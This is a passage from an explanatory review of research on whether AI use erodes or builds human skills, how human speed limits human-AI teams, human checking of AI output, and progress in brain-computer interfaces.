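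This is the best evidence of a loss outside an experiment, but it is indirect because nobody recorded which students used AI. The estimate rests on 6,698 answers, which are compatible with the odds having fallen by anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. But it is hard to think of another explanation for a decline that affects only the problems a chatbot can easily solve and coincides with shorter study times on those same problems.

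AI may also make people less willing to persist with difficult tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu (2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants. People did better at mathematics and reading tasks while they had AI, but after losing it they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu suggests that AI gets people used to immediate answers. The trials were too short to show whether people's persistence returns.

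Programmers face the same risk when they learn on the job. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked developers to work with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored substantially worse when they were tested without it immediately afterwards. Among them, developers who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who let it write and repair the code for them. The test followed a single task, so it measured what the developers had learned that day, not whether they had lost older skills.

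### Essays and brain signals

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the best-known study of cognitive offloading to AI, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Some used ChatGPT, some used a search engine and some used neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different parts of the brain were least closely coordinated. They were also worse at quoting from the essays they had just written.

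Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which they switched conditions. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that people who had relied on ChatGPT remained less engaged when they had to write without it. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt", after the shortcuts in software that save time now but create more work later.

That one session is the only part of the study that tested people after they lost the tool, and splitting 18 volunteers between conditions leaves very small groups. In a published comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of the study. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, add that it does not establish permanent changes in the brain. Weak connectivity during an assisted task may also simply reflect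 people doing less of the task. Showing that they had lost a skill would require evidence that their unaided writing got worse, over a longer time and in more people.

### Doctors who find fewer growths

Colonoscopy provides a way to test how AI affects people who are already skilled. An endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at procedures the doctors performed without it, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

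*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unassisted procedures before the software was introduced and 22.4 per cent after. If the software caused the fall, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients or periods at random, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain some or all of the fall. The doctors also still had the software for other patients, so the study measured what they did when it was temporarily unavailable.

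Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, took the software away. They followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 procedures, first before they had the software, then while they used it, and then after its removal. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

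| Endoscopists | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the software. Their detection rate still looked higher after they lost it than at the start, but the patients in that later period were older and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease, in which doctors find growths less often. The difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for this. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not change measurably.

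So the software helped beginners while they used it but taught them little or nothing that lasted. The average procedure after the removal took place four to six months later than the average procedure with the software, which is one of the longer follow-ups in the field. But the study is small. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 procedures or fewer after the removal, and the experienced group's results are compatible with a fall of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a growth. Together, the Polish and Norwegian studies do not settle whether experts lose skill by using this software, but if they do, the loss varies from place to place.

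### A model of long-term change

No classroom or clinical study has run long enough to show how years of AI use affect people's skills. One possibility is a vicious circle, in which people who delegate a task get worse at it and therefore delegate more. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* traces this idea to a survey of 299 students by Choudhuri and colleagues. Jolakoski and colleagues model both this circle and its benign opposite mathematically.

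Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills that a person has built up. Let *X* be the first and *Y* the second. Without AI, and with the coefficients renamed for readability, the model is

d*X*/d*t* = *m* − *aX* + *sY*

d*Y*/d*t* = *k* − *cY* + *vX*

The constants *m* and *k* are steady inputs. Reasoning fades at rate *a* and knowledge at rate *c* unless something maintains them. Knowledge supports reasoning with strength *s*, because an experienced person can apply what she knows to new problems. Reasoning builds knowledge with strength *v*, because people learn by thinking. Jolakoski and colleagues chose values to imitate ordinary ageing between 20 and 60. On a scale like an IQ test's, *X* settles at about 88 and *Y* at about 105.

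Machine capability, *Z*, changes much faster than either human variable. It quickly rises to a ceiling that depends partly on human ability and partly on technology alone. Jolakoski and colleagues analyse the version in which *Z* reaches its ceiling at once, so only the slow human variables still have to adjust.

AI affects people by changing *a*, *c*, *s* and *v*. Let *R* be machine capability divided by a combined human score. Each coefficient then shifts by

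ω × *R*⁴ / (1 + *R*⁴)

where ω sets the direction of the effect and its greatest possible size. The fraction is close to 0 when machines are much weaker than people, one half when they are equal, and close to 1 when machines are far ahead. From one set of benchmark scores, Jolakoski and colleagues put *R* at 0.54, which makes the fraction 0.08. AI would then have had only 8 per cent of its eventual effect.

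AI can help or harm by changing any of the four coefficients. A tutor that keeps students thinking might increase *v*, so that the same reasoning produces more knowledge, while a chatbot that does their homework might reduce *v*. If AI changes only one coefficient, reasoning and knowledge rise or fall together, because each supports the other.

Mixed effects are more interesting. Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster, by up to a fraction *n* of its normal rate *a*, but also strengthens *v* by up to a fraction *p*. Then:

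- if *p* is less than *n*, both reasoning and knowledge decline;
- if *p* is between *n* and 1.89*n*, knowledge rises but reasoning declines;
- if *p* is more than 1.89*n*, both rise, because people know so much more that their knowledge makes up for the harm to their reasoning.

The value 1.89 equals *ac*/*sv*, so it depends only on how quickly human abilities fade and how strongly they support each other, not on how capable the machines are. When *n* is 0.5 and technology contributes nothing independently to the ceiling, a *p* of 0.25 lowers reasoning by 5.8 points and knowledge by 4.1. A *p* of 1.2 raises reasoning by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2.

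In a worse case, people can no longer settle at any stable level. If AI greatly weakens *v*, people know less, then reason less well, and then learn even less. As human scores fall, *R* rises, which further strengthens AI's effect. In the calibrated model, the stable level can disappear once ω for *v* is more negative than −1.23*v*. As technology improves, the stable level approaches an unstable one until the two merge and vanish, which mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation. Shortly before that point, people would recover more and more slowly from small setbacks.

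Reasoning and knowledge can also rise and fall in cycles, but only under unusual conditions. AI has to make *s* negative, so that knowledge hinders reasoning, perhaps because people rely on what they know and stop thinking. Reasoning still has to build knowledge, and AI has to offset much of reasoning's decay. In the worked example, each cycle lasts 31.5 years, and fluid intelligence swings between about 9 and 43 on a scale where 100 is average. No society could function at those levels, and Jolakoski and colleagues present the cycle only as a structural possibility.

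All of these AI effects are assumptions. Jolakoski and colleagues tried different values of ω rather than estimating them from data, because they know of no study that has followed people's abilities through many years of AI use. The model therefore shows which combinations of effects would lead to decline or improvement, but not which is happening. It also caps machine capability at the level of a well-educated adult, so it does not cover the superhuman AI that worries supporters of the fixed-capacity view. Even when AI helps, people in this model rise to a higher stable level and stay there.

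### Which uses build skill

Across the trials, people tended to gain from using AI when they still did the thinking themselves, and to lose when it did the thinking for them. The pattern is not limited to people who chose their own habits. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool, for example by making the tool withhold answers or requiring learners to take notes. In four of the six, learners steered towards doing their own work scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In one of the others, students learned no more from a more structured tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the last, written advice reduced copying but did not improve exam scores. Designing AI use so that learners do their own work often helps, but telling them not to copy may not be enough.

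The effect of AI on learning also depends on how long students spend studying. Contractor and Reyes fixed the study period, and students with AI used the minutes they saved on writing to read and search. At home, students can stop early instead, as the ALEKS records suggest they do. In a study of Chinese secondary students, David Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that the loss in exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did just as well in the exam. Study time therefore explains much of the difference between the positive experiment and the negative records.

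Go professionals have an unusually strong reason to learn from AI rather than just use it, because they have to play without it and soon find out whether they were right. A student whose teacher marks only the finished essay has much less reason to learn, as does a doctor who expects the software to remain available. Existing expertise may also help, but the evidence is mixed. David Autor and colleagues (2026) found that senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant did better on later work without it, while junior ones did not. However, Guillermo Cruces and colleagues (2026) found that adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI.

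No study here has shown that people learn more as AI becomes more capable. Across 14 other studies, Contractor and Reyes calculate a useful but modest average learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4. It attributes this to ordinary coursework rarely needing the extra ability. Few researchers have tested learning with the much stronger models of 2026, so a larger effect is possible. But even a better tutor is limited by the student, who still reads at the same speed and holds about four items in mind.

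The gains in Go came from new knowledge, which has no such obvious limit. But Shin and colleagues compared play before and after superhuman programs arrived, and did not test whether each stronger program improved professionals' play further. For professionals to keep improving this way, AI would have to keep finding ideas that people can understand. Researchers studying AlphaZero filtered out some of its ideas as unteachable, and such ideas may make up a growing share of what these systems learn.

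## How far a person using AI is held back by the human part

People may not need to learn what AI knows if they can use it whenever they want. Using a calculator does not count against an engineer, and on this argument AI should be compared with a person together with her tools. Each improvement in the software improves the pair, but the size of the gain depends on how much of the work the person still has to do.

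### The notebook and the museum

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for counting tools as part of the mind. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They argue that if rotating a shape with the implant counts as thinking, so does rotating it with the button. Someone who objects that the button is outside the skull is assuming that thinking happens only inside it, which is the point in dispute.

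Their other example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. They list four features that make the case convincing:

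- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant;
- he can get at the information easily;
- he automatically accepts what he reads there;
- he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there. (They are unsure whether this one is necessary.)

Clark and Chalmers require only that the tool is generally there when needed. Someone could take Otto's notebook away, but people also lose mental abilities when they are asleep or drunk. Otto's link to his notebook is also slower than Inga's link to her memory. Clark and Chalmers respond with the example of Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind but who still believes what she can retrieve from it.

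Lucy's case is a good answer about belief, but it helps little with the question of keeping pace, because she would be slower than Inga at anything that required many facts. The Tetris player saves 700 milliseconds whether or not philosophers count the button as part of her mind. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the capacity a person has with an aid belongs to the person, but their argument does not show how large that capacity is.

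Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he holds that AI systems can in principle be part of an extended mind, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning care about which thinking they hand over. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go further. They want engineers to model AI as a component of the user's own cognition, and argue that safety depends more on how the person and the system regulate each other than on controlling the system from outside. One of their reasons is that AI already filters what people see before they begin to deliberate, so oversight that starts with conscious decisions comes too late.

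Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that it will be hard to measure. They suggest using the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's, which is roughly how well one predicts the other. But someone who accepted every suggestion would get the highest possible score while contributing nothing. As an alternative, they suggest measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, which would at least identify such a person.

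### Part of the mind or a delegate

Otto's notebook stores things he has already thought about, whereas an AI system asked for a legal opinion works out something its user has never thought about. That makes the system look more like a hired lawyer, and hiring a lawyer doesn't make the client better at law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Nyholm (2023) similarly worries that writing a prompt need not show any talent of the user's own, so the result may not make her more intelligent. He also considers whether the idea of an extended mind could answer this worry. The general objection, that a tool can be connected to a mind without being part of it, is almost as old as the theory. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces the still unsettled dispute to a 2001 paper by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa.

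Clark and Chalmers suggest that a secretary or an accountant could hold some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and access. This is plausible when an accountant remembers a client's pension contributions, but much less so when the accountant devises a tax scheme the client has never heard of, because the client hasn't accepted any of it yet.

It also matters who starts the process. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, connected a GPT model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and asked whether the database had become part of an extended system centred on the model. They concluded that it had not, though they did not think the case was clear-cut. A separate program looked up the passages and passed them to the model, whereas Otto decides for himself to open his notebook. The same test can be applied to the model's user. A mathematician who asks AI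 to check one step of her proof is in Otto's position, while an employee who spends the day approving plans that an AI agent sends her is closer to the model's.

In many cases, the work is partly the person's intention and partly the machine's suggestion, such as a sentence that the person starts and the software finishes. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for such work in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*.

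Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find a more practical problem with the comparison to Otto, who trusts his notebook without checking it. AI systems make mistakes confidently, so a sensible user checks their output. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". They prefer the term "AI extender", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold (2019), which does not require the user to accept the output automatically.

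This creates a dilemma for anyone who hopes to keep pace by merging with a machine. A user who accepts everything the AI produces has the seamless connection that Clark and Chalmers described, but she no longer directs the work. If she checks everything, she stays in charge but is limited by how fast a human can check.

### A tenth of the job

The cost of working at human speed is easy to calculate. Suppose a job takes a person one day without AI. A share *h* of it still has to be done at human speed, and AI does the rest *k* times faster. The job now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k* days, so the total speed-up is

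1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning in 1967 to programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a person has to do a tenth of a one-day job (*h* = 0.1) and AI is 100 times faster at the rest, the job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 days, a speed-up of about 9.2. Even an infinitely fast machine could not raise the speed-up above 1/*h*, which is 10. Licklider's gain of between six and seven times is this ceiling with *h* = 0.15.

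| Share at human speed | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

Under this formula, a person using AI improves more slowly than the AI does. Suppose *k* grew eightfold in a year, from 100 to 800. If the human share, *h*, stayed at a tenth, the pair's speed-up would rise from 9.2 to 9.9, a gain of 8 per cent. Cutting *h* to a hundredth would raise the speed-up far more than any improvement in the machine could.

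Working in parallel doesn't remove the limit on the speed-up. If the person reviews one piece of work while AI produces the next, the speed-up can rise from 9.2 to at most 10, because finished pieces pile up waiting for her review.

The formula also leaves out work that AI creates, such as explaining the task, waiting for an answer and correcting it. If this adds 0.05 days to the job in the example, the speed-up falls from 9.2 to 6.3. If it adds more time than AI saves, the person would be faster alone. This happened in a randomised trial by Joel Becker and colleagues (2025), in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved since, and Margondai and colleagues note that Becker's team treats the result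 as historical.

Measured speed-ups give a rough idea of *h* in real jobs. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants worked about 25 per cent faster with AI on tasks that suited it. If that means a quarter less time, and AI did its share at least ten times faster than a person would, then between 72 and 75 per cent of the job still went at human speed. The human share is probably smaller with today's systems, which can complete much longer tasks without help, but it would have to fall a long way before the machine's speed mattered more than the person's.

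### What a person can consent to

Speed limits what a person and an AI can do together, and the person's ability to make decisions that are really her own may limit it too. Kitamura (2025) models this second limit in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*. The paper is about machines connected directly to the brain, but its reasoning applies equally well to a screen and keyboard.

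Let Φ be the amount of information a person's brain can process in a given time, and let *I* be the amount of processing she can put into valid consent in that time. Kitamura considers three ways to do that processing. If the machine does all of it, the decision isn't hers. If her brain does all of it, the limit is Φ. If they share it, *I* depends on her brain and on *F*, the flow of information between brain and machine:

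*I* = *g*(Φ, *F*),

where *g* increases with both quantities. Her brain has to handle everything that passes between them, so *F* cannot exceed Φ. Therefore

*I* ≤ *g*(Φ, Φ).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how powerful the machine is. A better computer lets the pair process more in total, but it doesn't raise the limit on what the person can truly agree to.

Kitamura's result rests on the explicit assumption that any processing that directly determines whether a user's consent is valid must happen in the user's brain. This assumption keeps the machine's own capacity out of *g*, and the ceiling follows almost immediately. Someone who accepts the extended mind argument can reject the assumption, because if a notebook can be part of what Otto believes, a machine could be part of what makes a decision his.

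Kitamura makes an exception for living tissue. Surgeons might one day add brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to a person's brain. He counts this tissue as part of the brain, so it raises Φ, and the ceiling rises with it without limit. But he assumes that the risk to the person's identity grows with the size of the organoid. Whether there is a ceiling therefore depends on what counts as the person's own brain. Kitamura offers no measurements that could settle that, and the model contains no data.

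Even if the assumption is right, the ceiling may be less restrictive than it seems, because one decision can cover many actions. Patients agree to an operation without approving each stitch. An investor who tells her fund to avoid tobacco companies settles thousands of future trades in a few seconds. The function *g* also does not account for how useful the information is. A good two-page summary of a 200-page contract may help someone decide better than the full text would, even though her brain processes far less information. But she then has to trust the machine to leave out the right things.

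Kitamura then imagines AI growing exponentially, overtaking first the unaided brain and later the ceiling for a brain with a machine attached. He gives no dates, but the time between the two depends on the growth rate. If the ceiling were ten times the capacity of the unaided brain and AI's capacity doubled every four months, AI would get from one to the other in 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. He acknowledges that the model leaves out how quickly people could develop the augmentation.

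### When the person is the weaker partner

Both arguments assume that the human part, though slow, is worth having. People have tested this for longer in chess than in any other field. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each man could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He later wrote that the machine cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Mixed teams did better than even the strongest computers playing alone, and the winners were two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov thought they won because their better method of working with their programs made up for their weaker chess.

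The advantage disappeared as chess programs became so strong that a person who overruled them was usually making a mistake, and mixed tournaments lost their appeal. Correspondence players may still consult programs for days over a single move, and at the top level nearly all their games now end in draws. This leaves the players very little room to make a difference, but it doesn't prove that they contribute nothing, since perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw anyway.

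Experiments in other fields show a similar pattern. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 of them. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended on which partner was stronger:

| Stronger partner alone | Combination compared with that partner |
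|---|---|
| Person | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| AI | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments predate today's language models and used simple systems that sorted cases into categories, and that the results varied enormously between experiments.

Trials with language models have given mixed results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) asked doctors to work through difficult diagnoses. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors who had it mostly failed to benefit from its better reasoning. In a later trial, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors to decide how to treat patients in a set of cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher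 than those without, and about as high as GPT-4 alone, but took about two minutes longer per case. Doctors can therefore use GPT-4's advice, but adding a doctor did not clearly improve on GPT-4 alone in either trial.

Most workplace trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. Margondai and colleagues cite experiments in which 4,867 software developers completed 26 per cent more tasks with AI, and in which new customer-support agents became at least 30 per cent more productive. These results give employers good reason to buy the software, but they cannot show whether the person improves on AI working alone.

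### Checking the machine's work

A person who is worse than AI at a task might still be useful for catching the AI's mistakes. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand work to AI remain just as responsible for errors in the final product, which gives them a strong reason to check it. But people are often bad at checking. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experienced radiologists were also misled, but less often.

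Better AI can make human checking worse. Dell'Acqua (2022) found that recruiters who had a high-quality AI system read CVs less carefully, and made worse choices, than recruiters who had a deliberately imperfect one. Reading less carefully is reasonable when errors are rare, but it makes the remaining errors more likely to get through. Green (2022) examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies require.

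Reviewers could also check less. If the human tenth of a job consists entirely of review, and the reviewer reads only one piece in ten, her share falls to a hundredth of the original job, and the speed-up rises from about 9 to about 53. This is reasonable when a missed mistake does little harm, or when automatic tests catch most mistakes first. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find, which would show an organisation whether its reviewers are catching mistakes or only slowing the work down.

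AI can also help people check AI. In experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), two AI systems argued for opposite answers to a judge who lacked information they had. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit shrank or disappeared in other settings. Where debate works, a person can supervise reasoning she couldn't have produced, though she still has to read the arguments.

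AI companies have gone further than most in reducing the human share. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so human speed still limits that work too. Even if Claude did the full 26 per cent instantly while everything else continued as before, the total speed-up would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times.

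AI also speeds up the work that people lead, and the bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of the share that has not sped up. If staff are right that AI makes them 12 times as productive, the doubling in the models' rate of improvement would mean that this share is about 45 per cent of the process. Some of it is people reading results and deciding what to try next, and some is computers finishing training runs, which would take just as long if the people thought faster.

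## Brain-computer interfaces

If the person is the slow part of a human-AI team, a faster connection to the machine might help. Typing requires turning thoughts into finger movements, and a brain-computer interface (BCI) could skip that step. How much time this would save depends on how much of the delay comes from typing rather than thinking.

### From electrode to cursor

A BCI first has to detect brain activity. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, uses a robot to insert flexible threads with about 1,000 electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Each electrode detects the pulses of a few nearby neurons. Other implants rest on the surface of the brain or on the membrane around it. They do less damage, but each sensor picks up thousands of neurons at once. Software then reduces the recording to numbers, such as how many pulses each electrode detected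 in the last fiftieth of a second.

A program called a decoder turns these numbers into a command. To train it, researchers ask the user to try to move a cursor towards targets on a screen, so they know what she intended at each moment. In the simplest kind of decoder, the cursor's speed to the right is a weighted sum:

*v* = *w*₁(*r*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*r*₂ − *b*₂) + …

Here *r* is a neuron's firing rate, *b* is its rate at rest, and *w* is a weight learned from the examples. Suppose that when she tries to move right, one neuron goes from its resting rate of 30 firings a second to 50, and another drops from 20 to 10. With weights of 0.05 and −0.1, the cursor moves right at 0.05 × 20 + (−0.1) × (−10) = 2 centimetres a second. Newer decoders use a neural network instead of a sum, but they also learn from examples, without anyone having to know why a particular neuron fires.

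Brain-computer interfaces can also output text. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) assigned each letter on a keyboard to a finger and one of three movements: up, down or curled. Two paralysed participants tried to make the movements, and a decoder predicted the letters. A language model then corrected the predictions based on which words usually occur together in English. The decoder needed as few as 30 practice sentences.

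Decoders get worse over time because the signals drift, so the same intention produces slightly different numbers a few days later. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that it had trained software on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' recordings to compensate for this drift. Łysoń (2026) points out in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that the company's harder problem is now getting a signal that works every day without constant correction, rather than getting a useful signal in the first place. Neuralink says some users now recalibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day.

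### How fast patients can communicate

Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid of *N* squares, one of which lights up as the target. If the user makes *C* correct and *W* wrong selections in *t* seconds, her rate in bits per second is

log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *W*) / *t*.

In 2017, three participants using brain-computer interfaces reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second. The highest published rate is now 11.32 bits a second, which one Neuralink participant achieved in 2026, beating the company's earlier record of 10.39. On a grid of 900 squares, where each correct selection conveys about 9.8 bits, the new record would be a little more than one correct selection a second.

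Neuralink measured the record itself, and laboratories use different tests, so their results are only roughly comparable. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a collection of the company's published figures, an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second. In a different test, 48 able-bodied volunteers managed only 5 or 6 bits a second with a mouse. The Neuralink participant has probably matched ordinary mouse users and may have beaten them.

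Speech decoders work from the signals a person produces when trying to talk. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who used a speech-decoding implant independently for two years and worked full time. He averaged about 56 words a minute, according to a 2025 preprint by Nicholas Card and colleagues. The 99 per cent accuracy comes from tests in which he tried to say words shown on a screen. In daily use, he rated about 92 per cent of his sentences as mostly correct.

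In 2023 Sean Metzger and colleagues had reached 78 words a minute with another participant, but their decoder got about a quarter of the words wrong. Some of the best results compare with ordinary communication as follows:

| Activity | Words a minute | Errors | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing with an implant, fastest | up to 40 | | some Neuralink participants |
| Typing with an implant, Jude and colleagues | 22 | 1.6% of words | faster of 2 participants |
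| Speaking with an implant, most accurate | about 56 | about 1% of words in tests | 1 |
| Speaking with an implant, fastest | 78 | about 25% of words | 1 |
| Ordinary conversation | about 140 | | |
| Copying by an advanced typist | 120 | | |
| Silent reading | about 240 | | |

Neuralink itself reported the 40 words a minute. According to Tesla Mag, participants reached that speed by imagining their ten fingers, each of which stood for a letter. Jude and colleagues' participant with a spinal cord injury reached 22 words a minute, which Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* also gives as 110 characters a minute. At about one bit per character, that is under 2 bits a second. Even 40 words a minute is only about 3.3 bits a second, compared with 10 for the advanced typist. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors*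 reports that the participant with the spinal cord injury had 384 electrodes, while the other had 128 and managed 47 characters a minute. More electrodes may well explain the difference, but the slower participant also had ALS rather than a spinal cord injury.

All of these participants are patients regaining an ability they had lost. For someone who can barely speak, 56 words a minute is a large improvement, but a healthy person with the same implant could communicate faster by speaking. Healthy people have so far tried only devices that need no surgery, which are much slower. The 48 volunteers who averaged five or six bits a second with a mouse managed about 0.4 with a wearable BCI.

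The best cursor rate roughly tripled between 2017 and 2026, doubling about every six years. Speech decoding has improved faster, starting from about 15 words a minute and a 50-word vocabulary in 2021. But patients are still catching up with healthy people, and these growth rates may not continue once they do.

### Trials and approvals

Only about a hundred people worldwide have these implants in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Neuralink, whose American competitors include Synchron, Paradromics and Precision Neuroscience, has more than 30 participants. In the company's first patient, some threads pulled back from the brain after surgery, leaving only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes working. Neuralink says it got better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants and has seen no serious side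 effects from the device.

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial of its brain implant, the kind of study used to seek approval for sale. The trial will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices well enough to live more independently, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial but not the implant. Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or when the trial will finish.

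China went further in March 2026, when its regulator approved an invasive BCI for sale, which Chinese state media described as a world first. The device, NEO, is for adults aged 18 to 60 whose spinal injuries prevent them from grasping with their fingers. NEO is modest by Neuralink's standards. According to *China approves NEO commercial brain implant before Elon Musk's Neuralink* (Arora, 2026), its eight sensors rest on the membrane around the brain and do not enter the brain itself. A computer translates their signals into commands for an air-powered glove.

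Qazinform's *China greenlights world's first invasive brain implant* reports that surgeons had implanted NEO in 36 people, all of whom gained some ability to grasp. One of them, Dong Hui, could write his name again after nearly a year, though his months of rehabilitation may explain part of that recovery. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that another Chinese company, NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review in July 2026 with an implant that sits beneath the brain's outer membrane and is also meant to restore hand movement.

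### Writing into the brain

Electrodes can also send current into the brain to make neurons fire. *Minds, motherboards, and money* (Attiah and Farah, 2014) counts cochlear implants as BCIs. These implants have given many deaf people useful hearing. The inner ear sorts sounds by pitch along its length, so an electrode at the right place stimulates the nerve fibres for roughly the right pitch. Over several months, the user learns to understand speech from this crude signal.

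Vision is harder. The visual cortex also has an orderly layout, but stimulating one point usually produces only a spot of light, and a useful picture would need a great many spots that behave predictably together. Neuralink has been developing a visual implant called Blindsight. The FDA gave it a designation that speeds up review in 2024, but the company has not since announced a date for a human trial.

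Knowledge has no known map of this kind. A decoder can work well by finding any signals that reliably accompany an intention, even if it misses most of the neurons involved. But to write a new belief into someone's brain, a device would have to change the right neurons, and probably the connections between them, without disturbing what they already store. An electrode's current spreads to many cells and passing fibres, so it cannot easily target the right ones. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) also estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, while thoughts are spread all over it. Aleph is developing an alternative to electrodes, but its point about coverage is sound.

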